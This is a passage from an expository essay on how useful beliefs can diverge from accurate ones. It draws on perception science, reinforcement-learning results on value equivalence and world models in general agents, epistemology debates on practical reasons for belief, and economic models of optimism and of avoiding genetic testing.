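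"Accurate" is a modest standard here, since an agent with two colours still knows very little about amounts. The result also requires perception to stay the same from task to task. If the frog's colours changed whenever it got hungry, it could have a different useful fiction for each goal. Berke and colleagues argue that human vision does not change with goals in this way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. They acknowledge that psychologists still dispute how far goals can affect perception, and that the interface theory may be right about a dung beetle, which has few goals.

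Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, proves a general result that explains why the effect occurs, which simulations cannot show. Take two states of the world, square the difference between their payoffs, and average this over the tasks an animal faces. Merging the two states into one percept makes the animal's payoff estimates worse if the average is above zero, and does no harm if it is zero. For example, salinity levels 3 and 9 are equivalent for laying eggs, since both are worth 10, but for feeding they are worth 16 and 4, so the average over the two tasks is (0 + 144)/2 = 72. A new task can add distinctions that matter but cannot remove any. An animal with enough percepts should keep every distinction that matters to some task, and can ignore the rest. With too few percepts, it should prioritize the distinctions that matter most often or affect payoffs most.

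Dalla Riva also recounts an objection Anderson made to the interface theory in 2015. An animal that perceives only payoffs can tell that its level of some resource is wrong, but not whether it needs more or less. Even a single need, such as keeping the body's salt in balance, therefore requires some perception of quantity.

### Dire explanations

Beliefs may shift with the decision at hand more easily than vision does. In *Belief Utility as an Explanatory Virtue*, Johnson, Rajeev-Kumar and Keil (2015) asked whether people judge an explanation with dire consequences to be more probable because overlooking it would be worse.

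In their first experiment, 168 participants read about pairs of invented diseases. The diseases in each pair were equally common and shared most of their symptoms, but one caused mild soreness and the other a potentially fatal tumour. In the key case, nobody knew which of these two symptoms the patient had, so the evidence was exactly balanced. Participants said which disease they would treat and which they thought the patient had. The next experiment, also with 168 participants, replaced the diseases with situations such as screening bags at an airport or reading railway signals. The last, with 90 participants, made the evidence less clear by adding a feature nobody could check.

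Johnson and colleagues scored the answers from −5 (definitely the minor explanation) to 5 (definitely the dire one). In the table's bottom row, higher numbers instead mean stronger belief in the minor explanation.

| Average rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action, balanced evidence | 2.72 | 3.10 | 2.97 |
| Belief, balanced evidence | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Belief in the dire explanation when evidence favours it | 3.91 | 3.82 | 2.96 |
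| Belief in the minor explanation when evidence favours it | 3.25 | 3.68 | 2.28 |

The action ratings are sensible, because at even odds it is prudent to treat the tumour. The belief ratings for balanced evidence should be 0. They were significantly higher in Experiments 2 and 3, but not in Experiment 1. People also believed the dire explanation more firmly than the minor one when each had the same support, though this difference was significant only in Experiments 1 and 3.

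The bias is small, about half a point on a ten-point scale, and both signs of it appeared together only in the last experiment. Perhaps a tumour is easier to imagine than soreness, and vivid possibilities seem more likely. Johnson and colleagues answer that less clear evidence should make the explanations less vivid and so weaken the effect, but the effect did not weaken. Participants could also have read the question about belief as a question about what to act on, but the question about action was on the same page, and the order of the two made no difference.

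Someone with this bias counts the badness of missing a danger twice. Suppose that searching a bag has a utility of -1 and missing a dangerous bag has a utility of -10. A guard should then search whenever his credence in danger is above 0.1, a cutoff that already accounts for how bad a missed bag would be. If he raises his credence from 0.08 to 0.12 because a missed bag would be terrible, he searches when he shouldn't. If the evidence for and against danger is balanced, he would search even without the bias, so it doesn't change that decision. But it can still mislead him in a later one, such as whether to clear the building.

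### Models that predict only reward

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that maximize total reward. Some programs also learn a model of their environment and use it to plan. An engineer could train the model to predict everything, down to each pixel of the next camera image, but most pixels have no effect on reward. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm (2020) argues that a model with limited capacity should capture only what planning requires.

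Planning of this kind uses a value function v, which estimates the future reward available from each state. The program improves the estimate for a state s by a step called a Bellman update:

new v(s) = expected value of [r + γ·v(s′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The expectation depends on the model and on the program's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if they produce the same updates for all of them.

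A value-equivalent model can be false. Suppose a door leads half the time to a room with a value of 10 and half the time to a room with a value of 0. A model might predict that the door always leads to a third room with a value of 5. If the immediate rewards are the same, so is the update, and a robot plans equally well with this model even though the door never leads to the third room.

The falsehood starts to matter when the robot has other purposes. If a second value function gives the three rooms values of 1, 1 and 0, the true model predicts 1 and the false one predicts 0. Each additional function can rule out more false models. If the set included every possible function, only a model with the right probabilities would remain.

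MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, plans with a model of this kind. It mastered Go, chess, shogi and many Atari games although nobody gave it the rules. Its model predicts rewards, values and promising moves, but its training doesn't require the model to reconstruct the board. Grimm credits value equivalence for part of the success of MuZero and several earlier programs. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) emphasises that such models can ignore whatever is irrelevant to the task.

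### Agents that are competent at many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent cannot become generally capable without learning how its environment works. Some researchers had hoped it could. The term "world model" is ambiguous, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an estimate of the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, for every s, a and s′.

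They assume an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can reach from any other, and with probabilities that do not change over time. The agent has at least two actions, always sees which state it is in, and does not choose at random. It can pursue any goal made up of at most n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, and any choice between such goals. For each of them, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer who sees only how the agent acts on different goals can then find an estimate P̂ such that

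|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.3, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is off by at most 0.07. The same bound holds for an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) if n is 901. So even an unreliable agent must encode an accurate model if its goals are long enough.

The observer extracts the model by offering the agent bets on its own future. The agent has to return to state s and take action a there, say, ten times. At the start it bets either that at most r of the attempts will lead to s′ or that more than r will, and it succeeds if the bet is correct. If the probability P that an attempt leads to s′ is 0.3, the chance of at most 2 such outcomes is 0.38, and the chance of at most 3 is 0.65. A perfect agent therefore bets on "more than r" when r is 2 and on "at most r" when r is 3. From this switch, the observer can infer that the median number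 of such outcomes is 3, and hence that P is about 0.3.

Richens and colleagues tried a version of this method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. Even so, the average error of the extracted model shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

This does not contradict the work on value equivalence, which concerns models for a limited set of purposes. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent whose goals all end after one step needs no world model. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but its choices do not usefully narrow down the probabilities. They also caution that their theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model. The agent may not use that model to plan, and the theorem does not establish what the agent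 knows.

Two papers from 2026 relax the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is less than 1/2. At δ = 1/2, an agent could toss a coin for every bet and reveal nothing. The paper also shows that much simpler bets, each with two ways to succeed, are enough for agents that do not randomise.

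*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes that an agent performs well on average, rather than that it is competent at every goal. The proof uses a formula for how much an agent loses by betting badly. If the agent takes the worse side of a bet with probability w, and the true probability differs from 1/2 by m, its success rate falls short of the best possible by a fraction w × 4m/(1 + 2m). An agent with a 5 percent shortfall takes the worse side about 6 percent of the time if the true odds are 90 to 10, but more than a quarter of the time if they are 55 to 45. An agent that performs well must therefore usually get lopsided questions right, but it can often be wrong about close ones.

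### What success leaves undetermined

An agent can also be badly wrong about rare events. If P is 0.001, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 as before, Richens and colleagues' error bound is about 0.005, almost five times the probability itself. The agent could treat the event as impossible and still be as competent as the theorem requires, which would be harmful if anything important depends on the event.

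Some facts about causes make no difference to success at ordinary goals. Suppose half of all patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. An agent that has to predict or control how many recover will do equally well with either belief. Nayebi proves more generally that even perfect performance on his bets does not settle what would have happened to the same case under a different action. Richens and colleagues add that an agent can achieve its goals without knowing which of two simultaneous features of a state influences the other. It may need to know this if the environment changes. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent that copes well with many such changes must have learned an approximate causal model, as *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) recounts.

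It also matters whether the goals concern the real states or only the agent's observations. Cifuentes proves that his theorem holds even when the agent cannot see which state it is in, but only because the goals concern the real states, so an agent may achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. For example, a robot whose only goal is a clean floor in its camera image does not need true beliefs about the dirt behind the sofa.

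These results all leave out side value. The frog's perception of a pool doesn't change how salty the water is, and the agent's bets don't change the probabilities. But the sick woman's confidence raised her chance of recovery. If confidence generally has this effect, natural selection could favour overconfidence about one's own health, even in a creature with thousands of goals, as long as the health benefit outweighs the harm from the resulting bad decisions.

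## Whether it can be rational to believe what is useful

If natural selection did favour overconfidence about one's own health, that would explain why people are overconfident without showing that they are right to be. Philosophers disagree about whether the usefulness of a belief can ever make it rational. Some of the disagreement goes away if we ask separately whether it is rational to want a belief, to bring it about and to hold it.

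When dying unprepared lowers the sick woman's utility by 0.2, she gets 0.28 with the confident belief and 0.25 with the true one, so she has good reason to want the confident belief. She may still have no good reason to bring it about. If a hypnotist could make her confident, but his fee and the trouble of going lowered her utility by 0.05, she would end up with 0.23 and should stay at home. If they lowered it by only 0.01, she should go. Hardly anyone denies that practical reasons settle whether she should want the belief and whether she should bring it about.

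Suppose she goes and the hypnosis works. Her credence is now 0.9, which her evidence does not support, and philosophers disagree about whether it is rational for her to hold it. In *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, Kelly gives special attention to beliefs acquired through projects like this one and argues that the lessons also apply to attitudes such as fear and regret. Someone who will win a prize for fearing a harmless spider has a reason to want the fear, but the prize does not make the spider dangerous.

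Beliefs can also be useful because other people can detect them. Suppose a woman is selling a painting that she values only for the money it will bring. Her evidence supports a 0.3 chance that a collector will come tomorrow and pay 100 for it. A dealer who would pay up to 80 is in her shop today. He can read her credences from her face, and they always settle on a price halfway between the least she would accept and the most he would pay.

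| Her credence that the collector will come | Least she would accept | What happens | Real expected income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30 | She sells for 55 | 55 |
| 0.7 | 70 | She sells for 75 | 75 |
| 0.9 | 90 | No sale, and she waits for the collector | 30 |

She can't bluff, because the dealer would see through it. Her false belief raises the price because it makes her genuinely willing to turn down 55. Unlike the patient's confidence, her belief doesn't affect whether it is true, since it makes the collector no more likely to come.

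### Evidence alone

Evidentialists hold that only evidence is a reason to believe something. On their view, the patient and the seller should both have a credence of 0.3, even if that makes them worse off. An evidentialist can add that the patient was sensible to visit the hypnotist, and that being irrational makes her better off.

One argument for this position starts from what counts as a mistake in a belief. *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (Konek and Levinstein, 2017) retells an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If he buys margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in her record. Beliefs are like the detective's record. Paying her to write "butter" would give her a reason to write it,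 but the record would still be wrong.

Evidentialists have more trouble explaining why anyone should care about having rational beliefs. They can point out that well-supported beliefs tend to be accurate and that accurate beliefs tend to be useful. But Skipper objects in *Unifying Epistemic and Practical Rationality* that if evidentialism is correct, this usefulness is only a happy coincidence, because it plays no part in explaining what we should believe. Some epistemologists accept this result and compare the requirements of epistemic rationality to the rules of chess. A player who moves a bishop like a knight breaks the rules, but that matters only if she has some reason to play chess.

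### Evidence as a means to our ends

Epistemic instrumentalists argue that evidence matters because people need true beliefs to get what they want, and following the evidence is the best way to form true beliefs.

In 2003 Thomas Kelly objected that evidence limits what people can reasonably believe even when they have no interest in the truth of the matter. Côté-Bouchard's *Two Types of Epistemic Instrumentalism* illustrates the objection with two cases. Nancy has no wish to know the official beverage of Delaware, but a friend she knows to be extremely reliable tells her that it is milk. Max has missed the last episode of his favourite series and wants to avoid hearing how it ends, but a colleague blurts out that a certain character dies. It would be unreasonable for Nancy to think that her friend is wrong, or for Max to go on thinking that the character might well survive, even though neither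 of them wanted to know.

Côté-Bouchard shows that instrumentalists may be making either of two claims. The first, about the content of epistemic norms, is that being epistemically rational consists in taking the means to one's epistemic ends, such as having true beliefs. The second, about the source of these norms, is that we have reason to comply with them, whatever their content, because complying serves our ends. Similarly, if a law applies only to adults, being an adult determines whether it applies to someone, but not whether she has any good reason to obey it.

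An instrumentalist about the source of norms can therefore agree that Nancy would be epistemically irrational to reject her friend's word. The norm might simply be to follow one's evidence, whatever one wants to know. Her ends matter only in explaining why she should follow that norm. Côté-Bouchard discusses two such explanations. Nancy's other ends may give her a reason, since a fact about Delaware could prove useful or at least save her from embarrassment. Or she may have a reason to follow the evidence as a general policy, which serves her over a lifetime even if it gains her nothing today. Neither explanation helps an instrumentalist about content, who has to find an epistemic end that Nancy has in this very case.

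The patient is a harder case for instrumentalists than Nancy because the patient loses 0.03 by following her evidence, while Nancy loses nothing. The patient may also know that she is an exception to a generally good policy, and it is unclear why she should follow a policy she adopted for its benefits when she can see that it does harm. Rule utilitarians, who judge acts by whether they follow generally beneficial rules, face the same difficulty. An instrumentalist could say that the patient's credence is epistemically irrational but that she has no reason to be epistemically rational here. That position is consistent, but it implies that she has reason to follow her evidence only when doing so benefits her.

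Some philosophers appeal instead to the needs of a community, since other people may need to rely on what Nancy believes. In *The true, the good and the justified*, Gélineau (2025) argues that this approach would justify the wrong norms. It could permit some people to have false beliefs whenever that helped the group, and it has no satisfying account of what someone alone on a desert island should believe. Gélineau concludes that the value of truth explains only some epistemic norms, and that others come from the proper functioning of the mechanisms we use to form and revise beliefs.

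### Usefulness as a reason to believe

Pragmatists hold that practical reasons can justify a belief itself. Susanna Rinard, a leading defender of this view, denies that there is a separate epistemic kind of rationality and holds that the same considerations determine what a person should believe and what she should do. On this view, the patient is rational to be confident when dying unprepared lowers her utility by 0.2, but not when it lowers it by 0.3, because the confident belief then leaves her worse off. The seller is rational to have a credence of 0.7 but not 0.9.

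Skipper finds this position attractive because it gives a single account of rational belief and rational action, and because it makes it obvious why we should care about being rational. But he argues that it is circular. Decision theory judges an act by its expected utility, calculated with the agent's rational credences. If we judge credences in the same way, we need to know which credences are rational before we can work out which credences are rational.

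In the patient's case, the circle lies in the choice of which chance of recovery to use when calculating a belief's usefulness. The figure of 0.28 for the confident belief assumes that a confident patient has a 0.4 chance of recovery. If she used her own credence of 0.9, she would get 0.88. A pragmatist who prefers 0.4 because the evidence supports it is relying on a standard other than usefulness. Rinard has expressed sympathy for a circular rule of this kind and points out that it still excludes some combinations of beliefs, such as believing a claim while also thinking that one would be better off not believing it.

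Skipper proposes to avoid the circularity by starting from evidential probability, the degree to which a body of evidence supports a claim. He treats this as a fact about the evidence that doesn't by itself imply that anyone should match their credences to it. A rational credence is then the one with the highest expected utility according to the evidential probabilities, and a rational act is the one with the highest expected utility according to the rational credences.

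Skipper's proposal has an awkward result for the patient. A credence of 0.9 is the more useful of her two options, so it is the rational one, and given that credence it is rational for her not to prepare. But according to the evidence, a confident patient would do better to prepare. Skipper considers a version in which evidence determines rational action directly, which would favour preparing, but he rejects it because it gives up the idea that beliefs guide action. Yet a belief held for its side benefits is often a bad guide to action, and his proposal requires the believer to follow it anyway.

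A more familiar objection to pragmatism is that nobody can believe things at will. If a billionaire offered you a fortune to believe that the moon is hollow, you would want to believe it, but you would fail. Kelly and Nishi Shah argue that people can form beliefs only in response to epistemic considerations, not practical ones. If nobody can ever believe something on the basis of a particular consideration, it is doubtful that the consideration is a reason to believe it.

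The objection is that belief does not respond to the offer of a fortune as it responds to evidence, so it does not depend on belief being involuntary in general. Someone who looks out of the window and sees rain does not choose to believe that it is raining, but her belief responds to what she sees. Rinard grants that people cannot believe without evidence, but denies that evidence must therefore be their reason for believing. People cannot light a fire without fuel either, but the fuel is not usually their reason for lighting it. This reply suits a patient who has some encouraging evidence and dwells on it for the sake of her health. It is less helpful for the belief that the moon is hollow, because there is no similar evidence to dwell on.

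People have more control over what they accept than over what they believe. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* on a book by the philosopher Patrick Bondy explains that accepting a claim means being willing to treat it as true when deliberating, whereas believing it involves a feeling, or a disposition to feel, that it is true. The seller could decide to bargain on the assumption that the collector will come. If the dealer could see that she would stick to this, he would pay more, even though her credence was still 0.3. But once he offered 55, she would be tempted to drop the assumption, and he might see that too. Acceptance probably helps the patient even less, since she needs to feel confident.

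Practical reasons and evidence also seem to combine in different ways. A person should suspend judgment about whether it will rain if the evidence is evenly balanced, but she may go to either of two restaurants if the practical case for each is equally strong. Skipper reports that Selim Berker has used such differences to argue that the two are not reasons of the same kind, and that he and Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen have replied to Berker.

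### Two standards

Pluralists accept both standards. The patient's confidence fails the epistemic standard but meets the practical one, and so does a seller's credence of 0.7. Konek and Levinstein give the example of someone whose evidence shows that her partner is cheating on her. It may be epistemically rational for her to believe this and practically rational to make herself believe the opposite, if she can.

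Some pluralists, including the epistemologist Richard Feldman, deny that there is an answer to what she should believe all things considered, because they see no common scale on which to weigh evidence against happiness. Skipper thinks we can sensibly ask what we "just plain should believe", in the same way that we ask what we should do.

The patient herself may not need a common scale. She has to decide whether to see the hypnotist, and her doctor has to decide whether to show her the survival figures. Both are decisions about what to do, so the practical standard is enough to settle them, and neither person then has to decide whether to hold the belief. This narrows the dispute between evidentialists, pluralists and pragmatists. They can all give the patient the same advice about the hypnotist, but they still disagree about whether she has gone wrong in any way once she is confident. Showing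 that she was right to want confidence does not settle that disagreement.

### Beliefs that change the odds

In the cases so far, the evidence has supported a single credence, but it does not always do so when a belief affects its own truth. Carr recalls in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* that William James described cases in which "faith creates its own verification". Hilary Greaves made such cases precise in 2013, and Konek and Levinstein analyse several of them.

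In one case, a man is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. In another, an employee hopes for a promotion from an insecure boss who dislikes confidence. She can't hide what she thinks, and if her credence that she will be promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x.

The table compares these two cases with the patient and the seller. The patient's figures are based on the assumptions that her chance rises in a straight line from 0.3 to 0.4 as her credence rises from 0.3 to 0.9, and that dying unprepared reduces her utility by 0.2.

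| | Chance that the claim is true, given credence x | Credences that match the chance | Most useful credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumper | x | All of them | 1 |
| Employee | 1 − x | 0.5 | 0 |
| Patient | 0.25 + x/6 | 0.3 | Just under 0.75 |
| Seller | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The patient does best with a credence just under 0.75, which is high enough to help her health but leaves her enough doubt to prepare. Her expected utility is then about 0.325.

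The jumper can believe what is most useful without going against his evidence. Once he is certain that he will succeed, his chance of success is 1, so the evidence supports his certainty. An evidentialist has no objection to either that credence or a credence of 0, with which he is sure to fall, so he can choose between them for practical reasons. In the other three cases, only one credence matches the chance, and it is not the most useful one.

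### Denying one child to be right about ten

The beliefs in these examples are useful for health, money or a career. Greaves devised a case in which the conflict remains even for someone who cares only about having accurate beliefs.

A woman is walking through a garden, and a child is playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse. They can read her mind, and each of them will come out with a chance of 1 − y/2, where y is her credence that there is a child in front of her. She has to form a credence about the child on the grass and one about whether each of the others will come out.

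We can score her by adding up her Brier penalties, or squared errors, for the eleven claims. If she believes what she sees, y is 1 and each of the other ten children has an even chance of coming out. She does best to give each of those ten claims a credence of 0.5. Each credence is then off by 0.5, for a penalty of 0.25 per child and 2.5 in total. If she manages to deny that there is a child in front of her, her penalty for that mistake is 1. But all ten children are then certain to come out, and she can be certain that they will, so her total penalty is also 1.

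In general, the child on the grass costs her (1 − y)². If an event has a chance of p and her credence in it is also p, her expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p), so the ten other children cost her 10 × (1 − y/2)(y/2). The total is

(1 − y)² + 10(1 − y/2)(y/2) = 1 + 3y − 1.5y²

| Credence in the child on the grass | Penalty for that child | Expected penalty for the other ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
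| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.875 | 2.125 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The total rises all the way from 0 to 1, so complete denial is best. Greaves calls this an "epistemic bribe".

The size of the bribe depends on the number of children and the scoring rule. With three children in the summerhouse, the woman does best to believe that the child she sees is there. With four, every credence has the same total expected penalty, and with five or more, she does best to deny that the child is there. Under the log score, complete denial has an infinite expected penalty, but with ten children, a credence of about 0.06 has an expected penalty of 4.2, compared with 6.9 for full belief. Konek and Levinstein note that for any measure of accuracy, someone could construct a case in which taking the bribe improves the expected score.

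The case bears on how we identify what an agent wants. The woman could see perfectly well and care only about the truth, yet a stranger who saw her deny that there was a child in front of her might conclude that she could not see or did not care about the truth.

### Trade-offs between truths

Most people think the woman would be epistemically irrational to take the bribe. If they are right, rational beliefs are not simply those that lead to the most accuracy.

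Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, concludes from trade-offs of this kind that epistemic value cannot explain which beliefs are justified. Many epistemologists name something that is good to have, such as true beliefs, and define justified beliefs as those that promote it. Consequentialists in ethics similarly define right acts by their good results, and critics accuse them of being willing to sacrifice one person to benefit several others. Berker argues that epistemologists who define justification this way are likewise committed to sacrificing the truth about one claim for the truth about others, which almost none of them would accept.

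Gélineau replies that the comparison with ethics is misleading. An epistemologist can explain justification by its connection with truth without thinking that people ought to bring about as many true beliefs as possible. Wishful thinking is a bad way to form beliefs because those beliefs are not likely to be true. The same can be said of believing that no child is there when one is in plain view, no matter how many true beliefs about other children result.

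Carr traces the problem to the calculation of expected accuracy. In her example, a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you will do it. Before you heard this, your credence in success conditional on the teacher's statement was 0.5, so the standard rule for updating on evidence gives you a credence of 0.5 now. If we hold the chance fixed at 0.5, a credence of 0.5 has the lowest expected Brier penalty. But if we let the chance change with the credence, as it really would, a credence of 0.5 has an expected penalty of 0.25, while credences of 0 and 1 have none.

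Epistemic utility theorists have shown that the standard rule maximises expected accuracy, but their proofs hold the world fixed in this way. Ordinary decision theory takes account of an option's effects. Carr therefore sees a dilemma. Theorists who use the ordinary calculation can say that rational belief aims at truth, but they have to give up the standard rule. Those who hold the world fixed can keep the rule, but they can no longer justify it as the way to pursue the truth. Carr prefers to keep the rule, and thinks its defenders still need to explain why the fixed-world calculation matters.

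Konek and Levinstein try to provide one by distinguishing the act of adopting a credence from the state of having it. They judge the act by whether its effects make the world more as the agent wants it to be, and the state by whether it fits the world as it is. In the garden, the best act for a woman who wants only accuracy is to deny that the child is there. Once she has done so, though, she has evidence that all eleven children are outside, and she ought to regard believing this as more accurate than her own state of mind. She is therefore epistemically irrational, even though switching to that belief would change what the children did and leave her less accurate.

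They support the distinction by pointing out that many acts affect how accurate our beliefs are. Building a particle collider leads to more accurate beliefs about physics, and skipping breakfast might lead to less accurate beliefs about many things, but nobody thinks that this makes skipping breakfast epistemically irrational. Likewise, if the act of adopting a credence leads to less accurate beliefs, that doesn't make the act epistemically irrational.

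Konek and Levinstein reply to Carr by comparing following the evidence to choosing a birthday present. You could guarantee that your partner wants her present by buying socks and giving her a pill that makes her want socks. Paying attention to what she wants may succeed less often, but it is the better method because it fits the present to her wishes rather than her wishes to the present. Similarly, they say, epistemic norms are a good means to accuracy when we get it by fitting our beliefs to the world.

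This explains why taking the bribe seems epistemically irrational, but it also means Carr is partly right. Someone who wanted only to be accurate would have no reason to care whether her belief came to fit the world or the world came to fit her belief, so she would take the bribe. To condemn her belief, Konek and Levinstein also need the idea that a belief should fit the world as it is. An evidentialist will find that obvious, but a pragmatist can reply that it is only one standard for judging beliefs, and that the woman still needs a reason to meet it.

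Their account also implies that some people cannot be epistemically rational. Suppose the insecure boss is certain to promote the employee if the employee's credence that she will be promoted is below 0.5, and certain not to otherwise. Any credence below 0.5 is then evidence that she will be promoted, and any other credence is evidence that she won't, so she should always prefer a different credence from the one she has. Konek and Levinstein accept this, and argue that practical rationality can be impossible in the same way. They imagine a woman choosing between two buttons that can detect her preferences. The button she prefers pays $50 and the other pays $100, but if she has no preference, one pays $10 and the other nothing. If she prefers one button, she has reason to prefer the other, and if she is indifferent, she has reason to stop being indifferent.

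## Utility functions that include the agent's own beliefs

When the sick woman valued her confidence for its own sake, her utility function gave her an extra 0.1 for holding the belief. Economists have built fuller models of belief-dependent utility, where utility depends on what the agent believes as well as on what happens.

Many of these models start from anticipation. Someone who expects a good holiday enjoys the weeks before it, and someone who expects a bad diagnosis suffers long before any symptoms. Both feelings depend on the person's credences, and they are just as real if the holiday goes badly or the diagnosis never comes.

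### The happiest credence

Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, asked which credences would give a person the happiest life on average. In their model, people act to maximise expected utility as they themselves calculate it, using credences that may be wrong. Brunnermeier and Parker call this expected utility the person's felicity, because it includes the pleasure of looking forward to good results. The credences maximise something else, the person's well-being, which is her average felicity over all periods, worked out with the true probabilities. If she makes a decision in one period and gets the result in the next, then

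well-being = ½ × (the utility she expects) + ½ × (the utility she really gets, on average)

If only results counted, an agent would do best with accurate credences. Because anticipation counts too, she does better with some optimism, even though it leads to bad decisions. She acts on the same credences she enjoys, so if she looks forward to being rich, she also saves too little. She can't believe in something impossible, so she may be sure that her lottery ticket will win, but not that she will win without a ticket.

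Skipper's account of rational belief has the same structure, in which the evidence determines which credence is most useful, and that credence then determines the act. But Skipper describes how people should think, while Brunnermeier and Parker try to explain how people do think.

In an invented example of this balance, a man can invest in a project that has a 0.4 chance of success. Investing an amount *a* pays him *a* if the project succeeds and costs him *a*²/2 either way. If his credence in success is *q*, he expects *qa* − *a*²/2, which is highest when *a* = *q*. He therefore invests *q* and expects *q*²/2, but on average he gets 0.4*q* − *q*²/2.

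With equal weights on anticipation and results, he would be happiest if he were certain of success. An earlier version of Brunnermeier and Parker's paper allowed unequal weights, so suppose that anticipation has a weight of 0.25 and results a weight of 0.75. His well-being is then

0.25 × q²/2 + 0.75 × (0.4q − q²/2) = 0.3q − 0.25q²

which is highest when q = 0.6.

| Credence (and amount invested) | Payoff he expects | Real average payoff | Well-being |
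|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.0875 |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.245 | 0.035 | 0.0875 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.08 |

The credence that makes him happiest lowers his material payoff from 0.08 to 0.06 but raises his well-being from 0.08 to 0.09.

Some optimism makes the investor happier because a small bias raises the payoff he expects by much more than it lowers the payoff he gets. If his credence exceeds the true chance by d, he expects 0.4d + d²/2 more than an accurate investor would, and actually gets d²/2 less. When d is 0.01, he expects 0.00405 more and loses only 0.00005. The gain is first-order, meaning roughly proportional to a small bias, while the loss is second-order, meaning proportional to its square. The loss starts small because an accurate investor is already at the top of the payoff curve, where the curve is flat. The curve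 gets steeper further from the top, and at a credence of 0.8 the optimistic investor is no happier than he would be with the truth.

The curve has this shape because he can invest a little more or a little less. The patient deciding whether to put her affairs in order had only two options, so extra confidence did not affect her decision until her credence reached 0.75, when she stopped preparing.

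### Who wants the optimistic belief

Brunnermeier and Parker treat the process that biases beliefs as automatic and unconscious, so the investor with a credence of 0.6 sincerely thinks the chance is 0.6 and does not think of himself as an optimist. His bias looks like an ordinary mistake to him and to most observers.

One difference is that a motivated bias depends on how much he loses by being wrong. If anticipation had a weight of only 0.1, the credence that made him happiest would be 0.45. But someone who just makes mistakes may also think harder when more is at stake, so better evidence of a motive is that a person's errors keep favouring the pleasant conclusion.

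A utility function that contains a person's credences can be the same whether he values the beliefs as ends or only for the pleasant feelings they produce. If he wants only the feelings, he would give up his optimism for a pill that produced them, just as a patient who wanted only her health would give up her confidence for a drug that made her well.

Anticipation can make identical people disagree. In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's examples, everyone has the same utility function and can bet for or against an asset that does well with a true probability of 0.75. At the market price, two credences make people happiest, 0.82 and 0.38, and they do so equally. About 78 percent of people hold the higher credence and buy the asset. The other 22 percent hold the lower one, bet against the asset, and look forward to its fall just as eagerly. Neither credence is accurate. An observer who assumed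 that everyone's credence was accurate would have to conclude that the two groups wanted different things.

Leahy (2017), in *Constraints on belief choice*, warns that a careless model of this kind can justify any belief at all by saying that it makes the believer happy. In Brunnermeier and Parker's basic model, bad decisions are the only cost of optimism. Someone waiting for news that will not affect any decision should therefore be certain that it will be good. Leahy considers subtracting a penalty for departing from the truth:

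(1/θ) Σ p(s) ln(p(s)/μ(s))

Here μ(s) is the accurate probability of state s, p(s) is the credence the person adopts, and a larger θ makes distortion easier. The rationale is that obvious distortions are harder to maintain. Suppose the chance of good news is 0.4, and the pleasure of expecting it is 1 at full certainty and proportionally less at lower credences. If θ is 1, the person is happiest with a credence of about 0.64 instead of 1.

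Another objection is that people with accurate beliefs would do better and eventually replace the optimists. Brunnermeier and Parker reply that their optimists are harder to exploit than people with a fixed bias, because they become less optimistic when mistakes would be more harmful. They add that many economic environments reward risk-taking, and that happier people tend to be healthier, which is the same health benefit as in the sick woman's case.

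### People who decline to know

Oster and colleagues argue that so few people at risk of Huntington disease take the genetic test because a conclusive result would take away their freedom to hope. Their data come from a study that followed 1,001 people at about 40 sites in the United States and Canada from 1999 to 2010. Participants had a parent or other close relative with the disease and had not taken the test when they joined. About every nine months, they rated their own chance of carrying the gene from 0 to 100. An investigator also examined them for signs of the disease but did not tell them the result.

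Over ten years, about 7 percent took the test, and about 5 percent took it before they had any signs, although the laboratory fee was only $200 to $300. Participants with few signs rated their risk at about 40 percent, while their real risk was about 50 percent. As the signs accumulated, the real risk approached 100 percent, but the average rating rose only to just over 50 percent. Among participants who the investigator was at least 99 percent sure had the disease, the average rating was 52 percent, and 11 percent said they had no chance of carrying the gene.

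Untested people also made optimistic decisions. After adjustment for age, gender and education, people who knew they had the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as people who knew they did not. Untested people generally retired at the same rate as those who knew they did not have it. Only those with the strongest signs were somewhat more likely to retire.

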